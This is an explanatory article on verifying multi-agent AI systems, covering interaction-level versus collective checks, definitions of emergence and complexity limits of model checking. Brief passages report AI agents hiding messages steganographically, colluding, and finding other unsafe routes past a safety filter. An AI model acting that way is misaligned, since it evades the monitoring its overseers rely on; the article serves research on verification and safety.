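# Verifying multi-agent AI systems: local interactions and collective behaviour

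## Agents, interactions and collective properties

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment and affect one another. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles, trading programs in a market, and teams of language-model agents that pass work to each other. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next action, such as running a search or sending a message.

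The people who build and use multi-agent systems mostly care about collective properties, which are statements about the whole system, such as that no two robots ever collide, every order arrives, or all agents end in agreement. They can most easily inspect local interactions, through which agents affect one another, such as a message, a bid or the handover of a parcel. These usually involve two agents at a time. Researchers disagree about whether checking the interactions is enough to settle whether the collective properties hold, partly because they mean different things by "local".

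### A model of robots and a lift

*Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, a working-group report by Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues on large populations of interacting agents, describes verification as assessing how well a system meets a requirement. Testing does this by trying the system on particular cases, while formal verification does it by proving that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the two on the grounds that testing gives no hard guarantees.

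The usual model gives each agent $i$ a finite set of states $S_i$ and rules for moving between them, which may depend on what the agent observes. With $n$ agents and an environment in state $e$, the state of the whole system is $(s_1, \dots, s_n, e)$, where $s_i$ is the current state of agent $i$. A run is a sequence of system states that begins in an initial state and follows the rules at every step. The system has a property if every run has it.

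Suppose two delivery robots share a hospital lift, and only a robot that holds the lift's single key may ride. Each robot is working, waiting at the lift or riding. A waiting robot may take the key if the key is on its hook, and a riding robot puts it back when it leaves the lift. Three states for each robot and two for the key (on the hook or taken) give $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ combinations. If both robots start out working, they can reach only eight of these: four with the key on its hook and each robot working or waiting, and four with one robot riding while the other works or waits.

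Model checking is formal verification by an algorithm that covers every reachable state of the model, here all eight. The user writes the property to be checked in a temporal logic, a notation for what happens always, eventually, or until something else happens. Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean check a written proof step by step and are more general, but *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* cautions that they are not straightforward to apply to the code in which engineers write an agent's behaviour.

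A few terms recur throughout the field:

- A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens: two robots never ride in the lift at once.
- A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens: every robot that waits for the lift eventually rides.
- An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true: the number of riding robots plus the number of keys on the hook is one.

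Invariants are the main tool for proving safety. In the lift model, taking the key reduces the number of keys on the hook by one and increases the number of riding robots by one. Returning it does the reverse, and no other step changes either number. The sum of the two numbers therefore stays at one, so two robots can never ride together. This proof holds for any number of robots.

Liveness fails in the same model because one robot can repeatedly ride, return the key and take it again while the other waits for ever. A model checker would report this loop as a counterexample. The designer can fix the rule by making a departing robot hand the key directly to a waiting one. With two robots, neither then waits for ever, provided that every ride ends and that no robot stands idle for ever beside a free key.

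Some collective properties are quantitative. Bortolussi and colleagues consider an evacuation in which people's handheld devices relay directions from neighbour to neighbour. They want to know whether the routes ever form a loop (an invariant rules this out) and whether everyone reaches an exit. They also want to know the probability that a given fraction of people get the directions within a given time.

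"Safety" in this vocabulary is much narrower than in "AI safety" because it covers only the bad events that someone has specified. The vocabulary also applies to language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and ask whether it satisfies a temporal-logic formula, such as one requiring authentication before any access to data. They define the problem for the plan of one agent.

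### Three levels of checking, and two meanings of "local"

An agent-level check examines one agent alone, for example to see whether a robot always gives up the key when it leaves the lift. An interaction-level check examines a few interacting agents, such as two robots at the lift, to see whether either waits for ever. A collective-level check examines the whole system, for example to see whether any of the hospital's forty robots waits for ever.

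Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, make the most explicit recent case for treating interaction as a separate level. They define it as the level at which one agent's output becomes another's input under specific conditions, such as who can address whom, what each agent can see, who moves first and what each remembers. The level below is the single agent with its tools. They distinguish two collective levels above, one for groups and networks (where coalitions form) and one for whole populations (where cascades occur).

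Writers use "local" to mean sometimes a single agent and sometimes a small group of agents in contact. Bortolussi and colleagues include both meanings when they speak of local requirements on single agents or groups of individuals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) mean a single AI system evaluated by itself when they warn, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that a system may work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally.

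One of Hammond and colleagues' experiments illustrates why the difference matters. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions, where cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where in their set-up cars pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. An agent-level check of each model against its own conventions would have passed both, but an interaction-level check that put the two on one road would have found the clash almost at once.

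### The argument for verifying interactions

The case for aiming verification at local interactions rests on four premises:

1. Collective behaviour is in general too hard to verify directly.
2. An interaction among a few agents is not.
3. Guarantees about interactions imply the guarantees that people want for the whole system.
4. Deployed agents behave as the local model describes, and they interact only through the channels in the model.

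Bortolussi and colleagues observe that developers and users care about global properties, but the behaviour of individual members is more accessible and intuitive, and a model of the whole system typically has too many states to list. They conclude that the field needs compositional methods, which derive properties of the whole from properties of its parts. This conclusion does not imply that such methods already exist for these systems.

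The least controversial claim is that direct verification is difficult, because each added agent multiplies the number of combinations. The claim that small interactions are tractable is easy to believe for two robots with eight reachable states between them. It is less obvious for two language-model agents, which exchange open-ended text and may answer the same message differently each time. Dantas and colleagues note that this randomness breaks assumptions that classical verification relies on. Verifying a pair of such agents is easier than verifying a thousand, but it may still be hard.

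The disagreement is mostly about whether guarantees for parts of a system combine into guarantees for the whole. In the lift model, safety guarantees do, because the invariant concerns one robot and one key at a time and holds for any number of robots, but liveness guarantees do not. When three robots follow the repaired rule, the first leaves the lift and hands the key to the second. By the time the second leaves, the first is waiting again and gets the key back, so the third waits for ever. Any two of these robots would pass if checked by themselves. Bortolussi and colleagues raise the same issue about flocking, where simulated animals or robots move as a group partly by keeping their distance from each other. They ask whether the flock is correct if the distance-keeping rule is correct, and leave the question open. They add that combining true-or-false results has a clear basis in logic,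 while combining probabilities is more complex.

Similarly, policing a single agent's individual steps does not guarantee that its overall behaviour is good. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a filter blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study in a narrow domain, and the reviewers call for replication.

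The last premise concerns how closely the model matches the real system. On one benchmark in the same review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a requirement is mistranslated, a proof doesn't show that the system meets the intended requirement. Agents may also affect each other in ways the modeller left out. Hammond and colleagues cite demonstrations of AI agents hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones (steganography). However, Pierucci and colleagues stress that the interaction rules of language-model agents are design choices. An engineer who decides which agents can exchange messages, and enforces the decision in software, can make the premise hold more closely than anyone could for a crowd of people.

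### The argument for studying the group

Hammond and colleagues argue that multi-agent risks differ in kind from single-agent risks, and that solving single-agent problems will not automatically solve multi-agent ones. They identify three ways a group can fail: miscoordination among agents with the same goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion where people wanted competition. They believe capable agents can together produce disastrous outcomes even when each serves its own user faithfully and the agents' goals are very similar. They therefore want researchers to simulate populations of agents and monitor whole networks, as well as test single models.

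A small experiment shows how harm can accumulate. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite it was tested on how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly five points per rewrite. A reviewer who saw only one exchange might well accept a loss of that size, but one who had measured it and knew the length of the chain would not have been very surprised by the total.

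In the Noema essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents individually. They illustrate this with a parable in which a hundred fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten sail on and come home with the catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They still regard training safe individual agents as essential, and think an environment with more safe agents is probably safer, but argue that this training is not enough. Two boats are enough to show that the cautious captain loses a day's income, so interaction-level analysis can cover that part of the parable, but how far the bad example spreads depends on the harbour as a whole.

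Guidance for organisations has moved in the same direction. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration planned for deployment, over many rounds of interaction, because failures that arise from interaction take time to develop.

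None of this directly refutes the four premises, because most of it targets checks of single agents. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reported a finding that challenges the premises more sharply. When language-model agents played a word-matching game in pairs, population size alone could change or reverse what the population settled on. Baronchelli, a co-author of that study, grants in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that the behaviour of a single model still matters but calls the question "the wrong size for this world". If the outcome depends on the number of agents, checking one pair is not enough without an argument about how pairs combine.

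Studying the group directly also has weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues concede that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, and that a simplified simulation may not be faithful enough to predict anything. A sandbox trial, however large, covers only the runs that occurred. Pierucci and colleagues combine local and group-level study. They look for causes in the interaction rules, but establish the effects by running a population and checking whether the collective pattern appears. Their approach supports using local analysis to explain collective behaviour, but not as a substitute for observing the group.

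*Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching curriculum, offers a rule of thumb for choosing a method. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, may suit a few high-stakes interactions. Complex-systems theory, which studies large-scale patterns arising from many interacting components, may suit risks from a very large number of interactions, each of which may be trivial. The foundation presents the two as complements. The rule is less helpful where interactions are both numerous and high-stakes, as in automated trading. It also addresses only which model to write down, not whether anyone can then prove something about every run of that model.

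## What "emergent" means in a system of agents

Engineers often call a group's behaviour emergent when it surprises them. Boumaza, Tolba and Ober, in *Formal Verification of Emergent Properties*, use the word more narrowly, for properties of the whole that nobody can predict by analysing the components in isolation. These properties arise from interactions, so checking each agent separately misses them. This definition leaves open how hard the properties are to predict from the agents and their interactions together, and whether they have to be surprising or harmful. Writers disagree on both points, and their answers affect what a verifier can do.

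### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

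If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

Let $N(k)$ be the number of people whose threshold is at most $k$. In general, if $r$ people are rioting at one step, $N(r)$ people riot at the next, so the riot stops growing at the smallest $r$ for which $N(r) = r$. In the original crowd, $N(k) = k + 1$ for every $k$ up to 99, so the riot grows until it reaches 100 people. In the altered crowd, $N(1) = 1$, so the riot stops growing at one person.

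Ninety-nine of the people are the same in both crowds, and the average threshold differs by a hundredth of a point. Assessing these people one at a time would give almost identical results for the two crowds. Testing pairs would hardly help, because the original crowd contains 4,950 possible pairs and only one of them (thresholds 0 and 1) would both riot if left to themselves. The complete list of thresholds and the joining rule together determine the outcome, but an average or a sample of the thresholds is not enough to predict it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, point out that a crowd can be far keener to riot on average than Granovetter's and still do nothing, because everyone is waiting for somebody else to start.

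Granovetter found similar jumps with thresholds that look less contrived than evenly spaced ones. When thresholds follow a bell curve around 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where each threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator and nobody who would follow, so just over half produce at most one rioter.

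### Derivable, but only by simulation

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition that fits what scientists study in flocks, markets and evolving populations. His definition applies to systems whose parts change according to a fixed rule. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through the changes in the parts step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters or leaves the system later, and any chance events. If the property can also be derived by a short cut, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time directly, it is not weakly emergent.

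Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along the diagonal. A lone glider's path is not weakly emergent, because arithmetic is enough to show that it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. Whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider is usually weakly emergent. The fate of the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, is also weakly emergent. It keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and as far as Bedau knew, the only way to find that out was to run it.

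Bedau's condition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. This makes the definition independent of the observer but awkward to apply, since failing to find a short cut doesn't show that there is none. Granovetter's model has this difficulty once friends influence each other more than strangers do. He reports that his group resorted to simulation after repeated attempts to derive the range of outcomes mathematically failed, but a formula might still exist.

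Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, accepts that properties lie on a spectrum, from those with an easy short cut to those with none. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that lacking a short cut is not enough, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning describable in less than a full listing. Without some such condition, patternless noise might qualify as emergent.

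Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The philosopher C. D. Broad held an earlier version of this view in 1925. According to *Emergent Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such properties could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other wholes. A pair of agents is one of those other wholes, so strongly emergent behaviour in a larger system could not be deduced by analysing the interactions between its agents.

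There is little reason to expect strong emergence in software. Anyone with the code, the inputs and the random draws can replay a run of a group of programs, so everything the group does is deducible in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and he classes gliders in the Game of Life as only weakly emergent. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no flourishing research that uses it.

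The terms "weak" and "strong" emergence mean different things in different fields. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules, so the label depends on the observer's expectations. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, separates weak from strong by whether the phenomenon is compatible with a purely physical world.

### States that no agent reaches alone

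Computer scientists have tried to turn the idea into a procedure. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, build on a proposal that Kubik made in 2003. They treat each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and let all the agents write on one shared tape. What is on the tape at any moment is the state of the system. The procedure has four steps:

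1. Run all the agents together from a starting state until some state repeats, and collect the distinct states. Call this set $L_{whole}$.
2. Run each agent alone in the same environment and collect the states it reaches.
3. Lay the solo results over one another in every combination and every order. An agent's symbol overrides an empty cell, and if two agents claim the same cell, the one on top wins. Call the result $L_{sum}$.
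4. Subtract. The emergent states are $L_{\xi} = L_{whole} - L_{sum}$.

In Granovetter's crowds, the instigator riots even when alone, while each of the others stays calm when alone, so $L_{sum}$ contains just two states, one with nobody rioting and one with only the instigator rioting. The original crowd passes through 101 states, from no rioters to 100, and the 99 that are not in $L_{sum}$ are emergent. The altered crowd passes through only the two states in $L_{sum}$, so it has no emergent states.

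Szabo and Teo's example is a flock of five ducks and five geese on an eight-by-eight grid. The birds avoid collisions, match the velocity of nearby birds of their own kind and stay close to them. A bird alone flies straight. In their run, the state at step 12 is the same as the state at step 4, so there are 12 distinct states, and all but the starting state are emergent. Szabo and Teo define a flock only after identifying the emergent states: at least five birds of one kind flying together, each next to another of its kind. Ten of the 11 emergent states fit this definition.

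Roughly speaking, the subtraction picks out states in which some agent is in a condition that it would never reach by itself. This test is weak, because two birds that swerve once to avoid each other already pass it. It also misses failures that lie in the order of events. In the earlier example of three robots sharing a lift, two pass the key back and forth while the third waits for ever. Each robot alone works, waits and rides, so $L_{sum}$ already contains every state that the three pass through, and $L_{\xi}$ is empty despite the failure.

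### The gap between global and local specifications

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence by reference to what the designer wanted. Write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the specification of the whole system. The designer usually can't build this into each agent directly, because agents see only part of their surroundings and because it is hard to work backwards from a joint goal to individual actions. Instead the designer gives each agent $i$ a local specification $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$, for example a reward for reaching a target. Emergence then consists of behaviour that satisfies all the local specifications and violates the global one. It can occur whenever

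$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_n \neq \mathcal{F}^*.$$

Agents may also fall short of their own local specifications, which Altmann and colleagues treat as a separate source of error.

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to show the effect. Each agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan their routes and others learn them by trial and error, but none takes the other agent into account, as might happen with products from different vendors. In one world, two agents collect coins laid out along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally close to two of the coins. If it heads for the one on the right, the other agent gets there first, and the left agent then follows it from coin to coin without collecting any. When the coins were placed at random, this chase occurred in 15 of 20 layouts.

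The other world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent's target is in the opposite room. Both agents start the same distance from the doorway, arrive together and block each other until the run reaches its 30-step limit.

Altmann and colleagues fixed the failure in both worlds by changing the local specifications. They made the penalty for each step depend on the row, which sent the left planning agent to the upper coins. In the two rooms, they gave one learning agent an extra tile to visit first, so the two agents reached the doorway at different times and both finished in an average of 13 steps. These repairs worked because they had already watched the failure and knew the map.

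Both failures need only two agents, and a single trial of the pair in the wrong layout exposes them. An interaction-level check can therefore be enough to detect emergence in this sense. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are simple and that the global specification may not be accurately known in practice.

### Sums, surprises and mistakes

Some collective properties are just sums. Bedau calls a property "resultant" if it follows easily from the properties of the components. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles, their total loss of accuracy was close to resultant, because it was roughly the sum of the small losses. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, notes that a popular definition of emergence, as unexpected properties of the whole that no component has, is broad enough to include sums.

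Surprise is a poor test of emergence because it fades with experience. A programmer who has watched a thousand simulated flocks expects the next one to form, but the exact flight paths are no easier to derive than before.

Emergent behaviour can be intended or unintended, although Luong describes one school of thought that reserves the word "emergent" for effects that are both unexpected and undesirable. An animator may deliberately create a flock by giving each member rules about its neighbours. Unintended behaviour is also not always emergent. If a robot keeps the lift key because of a programming error, an agent-level check would catch it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses Jochen Fromm's much wider classification, which counts a technical system's correct function as intentional emergence and its ordinary faults as unintentional emergence. Used that widely, the word no longer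 distinguishes behaviour that agent-level checks would miss from behaviour they would catch.

The definitions disagree even on simple cases:

| Case | Bedau: derivable only by simulation? | Szabo and Teo: states no agent reaches alone? | Altmann and colleagues: global specification fails while local ones hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 | Hardly: counting thresholds settles it | Yes, 99 of them | Yes, if the aim was to prevent a riot |
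| Same crowd with 1 changed to 2 | Hardly, for the same reason | No | No, if one rioter is not a riot |
| Lone glider | No: arithmetic is enough | Yes: cells come alive that would stay dead alone | No answer until someone states an aim |
| Flock | Probably, for the exact flight paths | Yes | No, if the designer wanted a flock |

None of the four is strongly emergent. The crowd's outcome flips when one person changes, which is what many people mean by emergence, but a short count is enough to predict it. Being sensitive to small changes and being hard to derive are separate properties, and a verifier may face either without the other.

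### What a verifier can use

Bedau's definition helps an analyst choose a method. The analyst can calculate the answer if a short cut exists, but otherwise has to work through the states. Even that is sometimes not enough, since no algorithm can decide for every Life pattern whether it ever settles down. Weakly emergent properties can still be proved in some cases. Boumaza and colleagues verified two oscillating Life patterns by refinement, which proves that a detailed model is faithful to a simpler one, and used the model checker UPPAAL to verify properties of a simulated flock.

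A verifier also seldom needs the exact outcome. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which cells need exactly three living neighbours to come alive or to survive. Predicting exactly what remains of a random pattern takes a simulation, but every pattern he describes shrinks quickly to a few small, stable or blinking remnants. He learned this by watching runs, not by proof, but a safety case could use this kind of coarse statement if somebody proved it.

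Altmann and colleagues' definition fits most directly into formal verification. The global specification is the property to check, and any emergent failure is a counterexample. Its weakness is that somebody must have written the specification. A model checker given only the property "no two robots ever collide" will not report that the robots have started to chase one another. Catching unforeseen emergence therefore depends first on what the specification covers, and only then on proof methods and computing power.

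Szabo and Teo's method offers a partial answer, because it lists emergent states without anyone specifying what to look for. But $L_{sum}$ grew from 767 states for four birds to 13.3 million for ten, although the ten birds together passed through only 26 states on average. The ten-bird calculation took about an hour.

They therefore devised a short cut that skips $L_{sum}$. It measures how far the agents have moved from their starting states because of their neighbours, and classes a state as emergent if the result exceeds a threshold. It handled 1,024 birds on a much larger grid in about nine hours, but it classed 4,060 of the 4,072 states as emergent, which gives an engineer little guidance. A higher threshold shortens the list but may drop something important. The short cut also covers only direct interactions, and its results depend on which attributes the user chooses to measure. With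 either version, an expert still has to decide which states matter, and each list describes a run from one starting state.

A statistical approach avoids some of this effort. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten language-model agents that each guess a number, aiming to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. For each pair of agents, one of the paper's tests measures how much information about the pair's next guesses their two current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. The test does not require choosing a group-level quantity in advance, but it can detect only effects that show up in pairs.

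Riedl found signs of emergence under all three sets of instructions he tried. Only the groups whose agents had distinct personas and were told to think about what the others might do showed complementary behaviour directed at the goal. A positive result on a test for emergence is therefore a reason to look more closely at a group, but an engineer can't tell from it whether to require or forbid the behaviour.

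## Why exact verification of collective behaviour is hard

A model checker can in principle determine whether a group of agents can ever do something its specification forbids, by checking every state the group can reach. The case for checking local interactions starts from the premise that this is usually too hard. Several theorems support that premise. Some show that the check can take extremely long, and stronger ones show that no algorithm can carry it out for every system.

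### Joint states multiply

If $n$ agents have $k$ states each, the group has up to $k^n$ joint states. Ten agents with eight states each have $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion. Twenty have about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$, and a program that examined a billion of these per second would need more than 36 years. Computer scientists call this exponential growth "state explosion", and it is the main practical reason for wanting to check pairs of agents instead. Any two of the twenty agents have only 64 joint states, and all 190 pairs have a total of 12,160.

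These totals are upper limits, since a group may reach only a few of its joint states. The two robots that shared a hospital lift reached 8 out of 18. But *On the Complexity of Verifying Concurrent Transition Systems* (Harel, Kupferman and Vardi, 2002) describes a very simple system that reaches all of them, a row of $n$ components that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all start at 0. At every step the first component flips, and each of the others flips exactly when all the components before it hold a 1. The row counts in binary and passes through all $2^n$ joint states before it repeats. With 40 components, they all hold a 1 together for the first time after about 1.1 trillion steps, so a test run would have to last that long to show that "the components never all hold a 1" is false. The paper also mentions a version with even more local interactions, in which each component has four states and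 depends only on the one before it.

Model checkers can sometimes handle systems with a very large number of states. Clarke, Grumberg and Long recall in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that model checking could handle only a few thousand states when it was new, but that the manageable size had grown dramatically about ten years later. Much of the improvement came from describing a large set of states with a compact formula instead of listing its members. For example, if twenty agents each have eight states, one of which is "holding the key", a short formula stating that exactly one agent holds the key covers about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ joint states. This method works when the system is regular enough for the formulas to stay short.

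In *Multi-Agent Systems with Virtual Stigmergy*, De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2020) applied formal verification to a flocking model that earlier researchers had only simulated. They still think simulation may be more effective for larger systems, because of the size of the state space, and regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Working from the separate agents

Harel and colleagues cite a theorem that model checking a system described component by component is PSPACE-complete, even if the property to be checked is always the same. This limits how much an algorithm could gain by working directly from the descriptions of the agents and never building the joint system, even though those descriptions are short. Twenty agents with eight states each, for example, have 160 local states in total. Since the problem is this hard even for a fixed property, the difficulty comes from combining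 the agents and does not depend on elaborate requirements.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long the algorithm takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it.

Model checking belongs to PSPACE because an algorithm can search for a bad state without storing the states it has already visited. It guesses one step at a time and stores only the current joint state (60 bits for the twenty agents) and a count of the steps so far, which it uses to stop at a fixed limit. A theorem by Walter Savitch shows that the guessing can be removed if the memory is roughly squared. The resulting algorithm needs little memory but may revisit the same states many times. Practical tools usually store visited states to avoid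 this repetition, so they often run out of memory.

Checking whether a group of agents can reach a given state is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because the group can imitate a computer with limited memory. One agent represents each memory cell, and the agents' rules for changing state carry out the program. The group can reach a state marked "accept" exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast method for checking groups would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Nobody has found one, and its existence would imply that P = NP.

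In practice, a general-purpose model checker may finish quickly on one system of twenty agents and never finish on another, so the number of agents alone is a poor guide to whether it will finish.

### Groups of every size

Designers often don't know how many agents there will be, and a proof for twenty robots does not cover twenty-one. Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of agents at once. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. The result holds even if each agent has only finitely many states, as *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) notes.

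The reason is that a group without a size limit can act as a general-purpose computer. The standard mathematical model of such a computer is the Turing machine, in which a control unit with finitely many states moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. The machine can use as much tape as it needs. No algorithm can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine eventually accepts. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches how to turn this into a fact about agents:

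1. Each agent plays one cell of the tape. It stores the symbol in that cell, whether the control unit is currently there and, if so, which state the control unit is in. A fixed, finite number of states is enough for this.
2. The agents form a row and exchange messages with their left and right neighbours. When the control unit moves, the agent that has it rewrites its own symbol and passes the new control state to the neighbour.
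3. The "unsafe" event is that some agent holds the machine's accepting state.
4. If the machine accepts, it does so after using some finite number $N$ of cells, so a row of $N$ agents reaches the unsafe event. If the machine never accepts, no row of any length does.

An algorithm that could tell whether any group size is unsafe would therefore also tell whether the machine accepts, which is impossible.

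Each row has finitely many joint states, so a model checker can work through rows of one, two, three agents and so on. This search will eventually find a fault if there is one, but otherwise it never ends, and in general the tester cannot tell when it is safe to stop.

The interactions in this system are trivial, since neighbours only signal to each other where the control unit has gone. An engineer could check that every possible exchange between two neighbours follows the rules and still have no general way to predict what the row will do. Undecidability supports the argument for local verification by showing that collective behaviour is hard to verify, but it also counts against that argument because it applies to every method, including those that check only pairs. A procedure that checked only pairs and always reached the right verdict about groups of every size would solve the undecidable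 problem, which is impossible. A local method that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore sometimes give none, unless its user restricts it to systems with a helpful structure. PSPACE-completeness places a similar but weaker limit on verifying a fixed group, since quick checks of all the pairs cannot always settle the question unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast solution.

Later proofs usually replace the tape with two counters. A machine that can add one to either counter, subtract one and test for zero is as powerful as a Turing machine. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, outlines the standard construction, in which one agent acts as the controller and $n$ others jointly store the counters. These $n$ agents can store values up to $n$, which is enough to simulate the machine's first $n$ steps.

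*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) uses this approach for algorithms that proceed in rounds. Each counter's value is the number of agents in a particular location, and the remaining agents wait in reserve. The agents don't need to be ordered, because only the number in each location matters. However, several agents may respond to a single "add one" message, which would increase the counter by more than one.

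Some restrictions on communication make the problem decidable again. Esparza points out that the row of tape cells depends on each agent knowing its neighbours. If the agents are anonymous and can only broadcast to everyone, an algorithm can always decide whether any of them can reach an unsafe state. But having the agents run identical code does not by itself make the problem decidable. Bloem and colleagues credit Suzuki with proving undecidability for identical agents in a ring that pass round a single token carrying a value. According to *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026), research has therefore concentrated on finding classes of systems for which the problem is decidable.

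### Averages can be undecidable too

Many collective properties are averages, such as the fraction of agents that end up in a given state. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) used a standard model from physics to prove that averages are not always easier to predict than details.

The model is the Ising lattice, a grid in which each site $x$ has a value $s_x$ of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

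$$H = \sum c_{x,y}\, s_x s_y + \sum M_x s_x,$$

where $c_{x,y}$ is the strength of the interaction between neighbours $x$ and $y$, and $M_x$ is an outside influence on site $x$. The ground state is the arrangement with the least energy. In a periodic lattice, one finite block of interactions repeats across the whole grid, so a short description specifies all of it.

Gu and colleagues designed blocks that compute a chosen logical function. When the values along one edge of a block are fixed, its lowest-energy arrangement, called the ground state, has the function's result on the opposite edge. Layers of these blocks can reproduce the history of a cellular automaton, a system of cells that all follow one update rule, as in the Game of Life. Each layer of the lattice holds one time step. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can work out the lattice's ground state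 in every case.

Gu and colleagues extended this to averages by adding "magnifier" blocks, each of which fills with either all 0s or all 1s depending on a single input. If the magnifiers are large enough, the fraction of sites with value 1 depends almost entirely on how many of the automaton's cells are alive on average, which depends on the outcome of the computation. This fraction, which physicists call the magnetisation, is therefore undecidable, as are several other large-scale quantities, including the correlation between sites a fixed distance apart.

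The proof needs an infinite lattice. For a finite one, a computer could, at least in principle, find the ground state by trying every arrangement. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this objection and accept that many periodic Ising systems are soluble in practice. They reply that physicists need the infinite limit to make sense of concepts such as phase transitions. This reply is less convincing for verification, where each group is finite even if its size is unknown. A ground state is also a static arrangement, not a run of a system over time. Still, the proof rules out the general claim that averaging makes a collective property easy to derive from local rules. Particular systems may be easier to predict. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* investigates whether an undecidable automaton can have a predictable, simplified large-scale description.

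### Agents that meet in pairs

Angluin and colleagues introduced population protocols, which need neither a fixed layout nor an infinite grid, to study networks of mobile sensors with very little computing power. In *Population Protocols*, Esparza (2021) defines them as consisting of any number of identical agents, each with the same finite set of states. At every step, two agents chosen uniformly at random meet, and a fixed table determines their new states from their current ones. Each state has an output, yes or no. The agents must answer a yes-or-no question about their starting states, such as whether more of them were red than blue.

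The group has answered when it reaches a stable consensus, meaning that every agent has the same output and no later meeting can change this. A protocol is well specified if, for every starting configuration, there is one answer on which the group reaches a stable consensus with probability 1.

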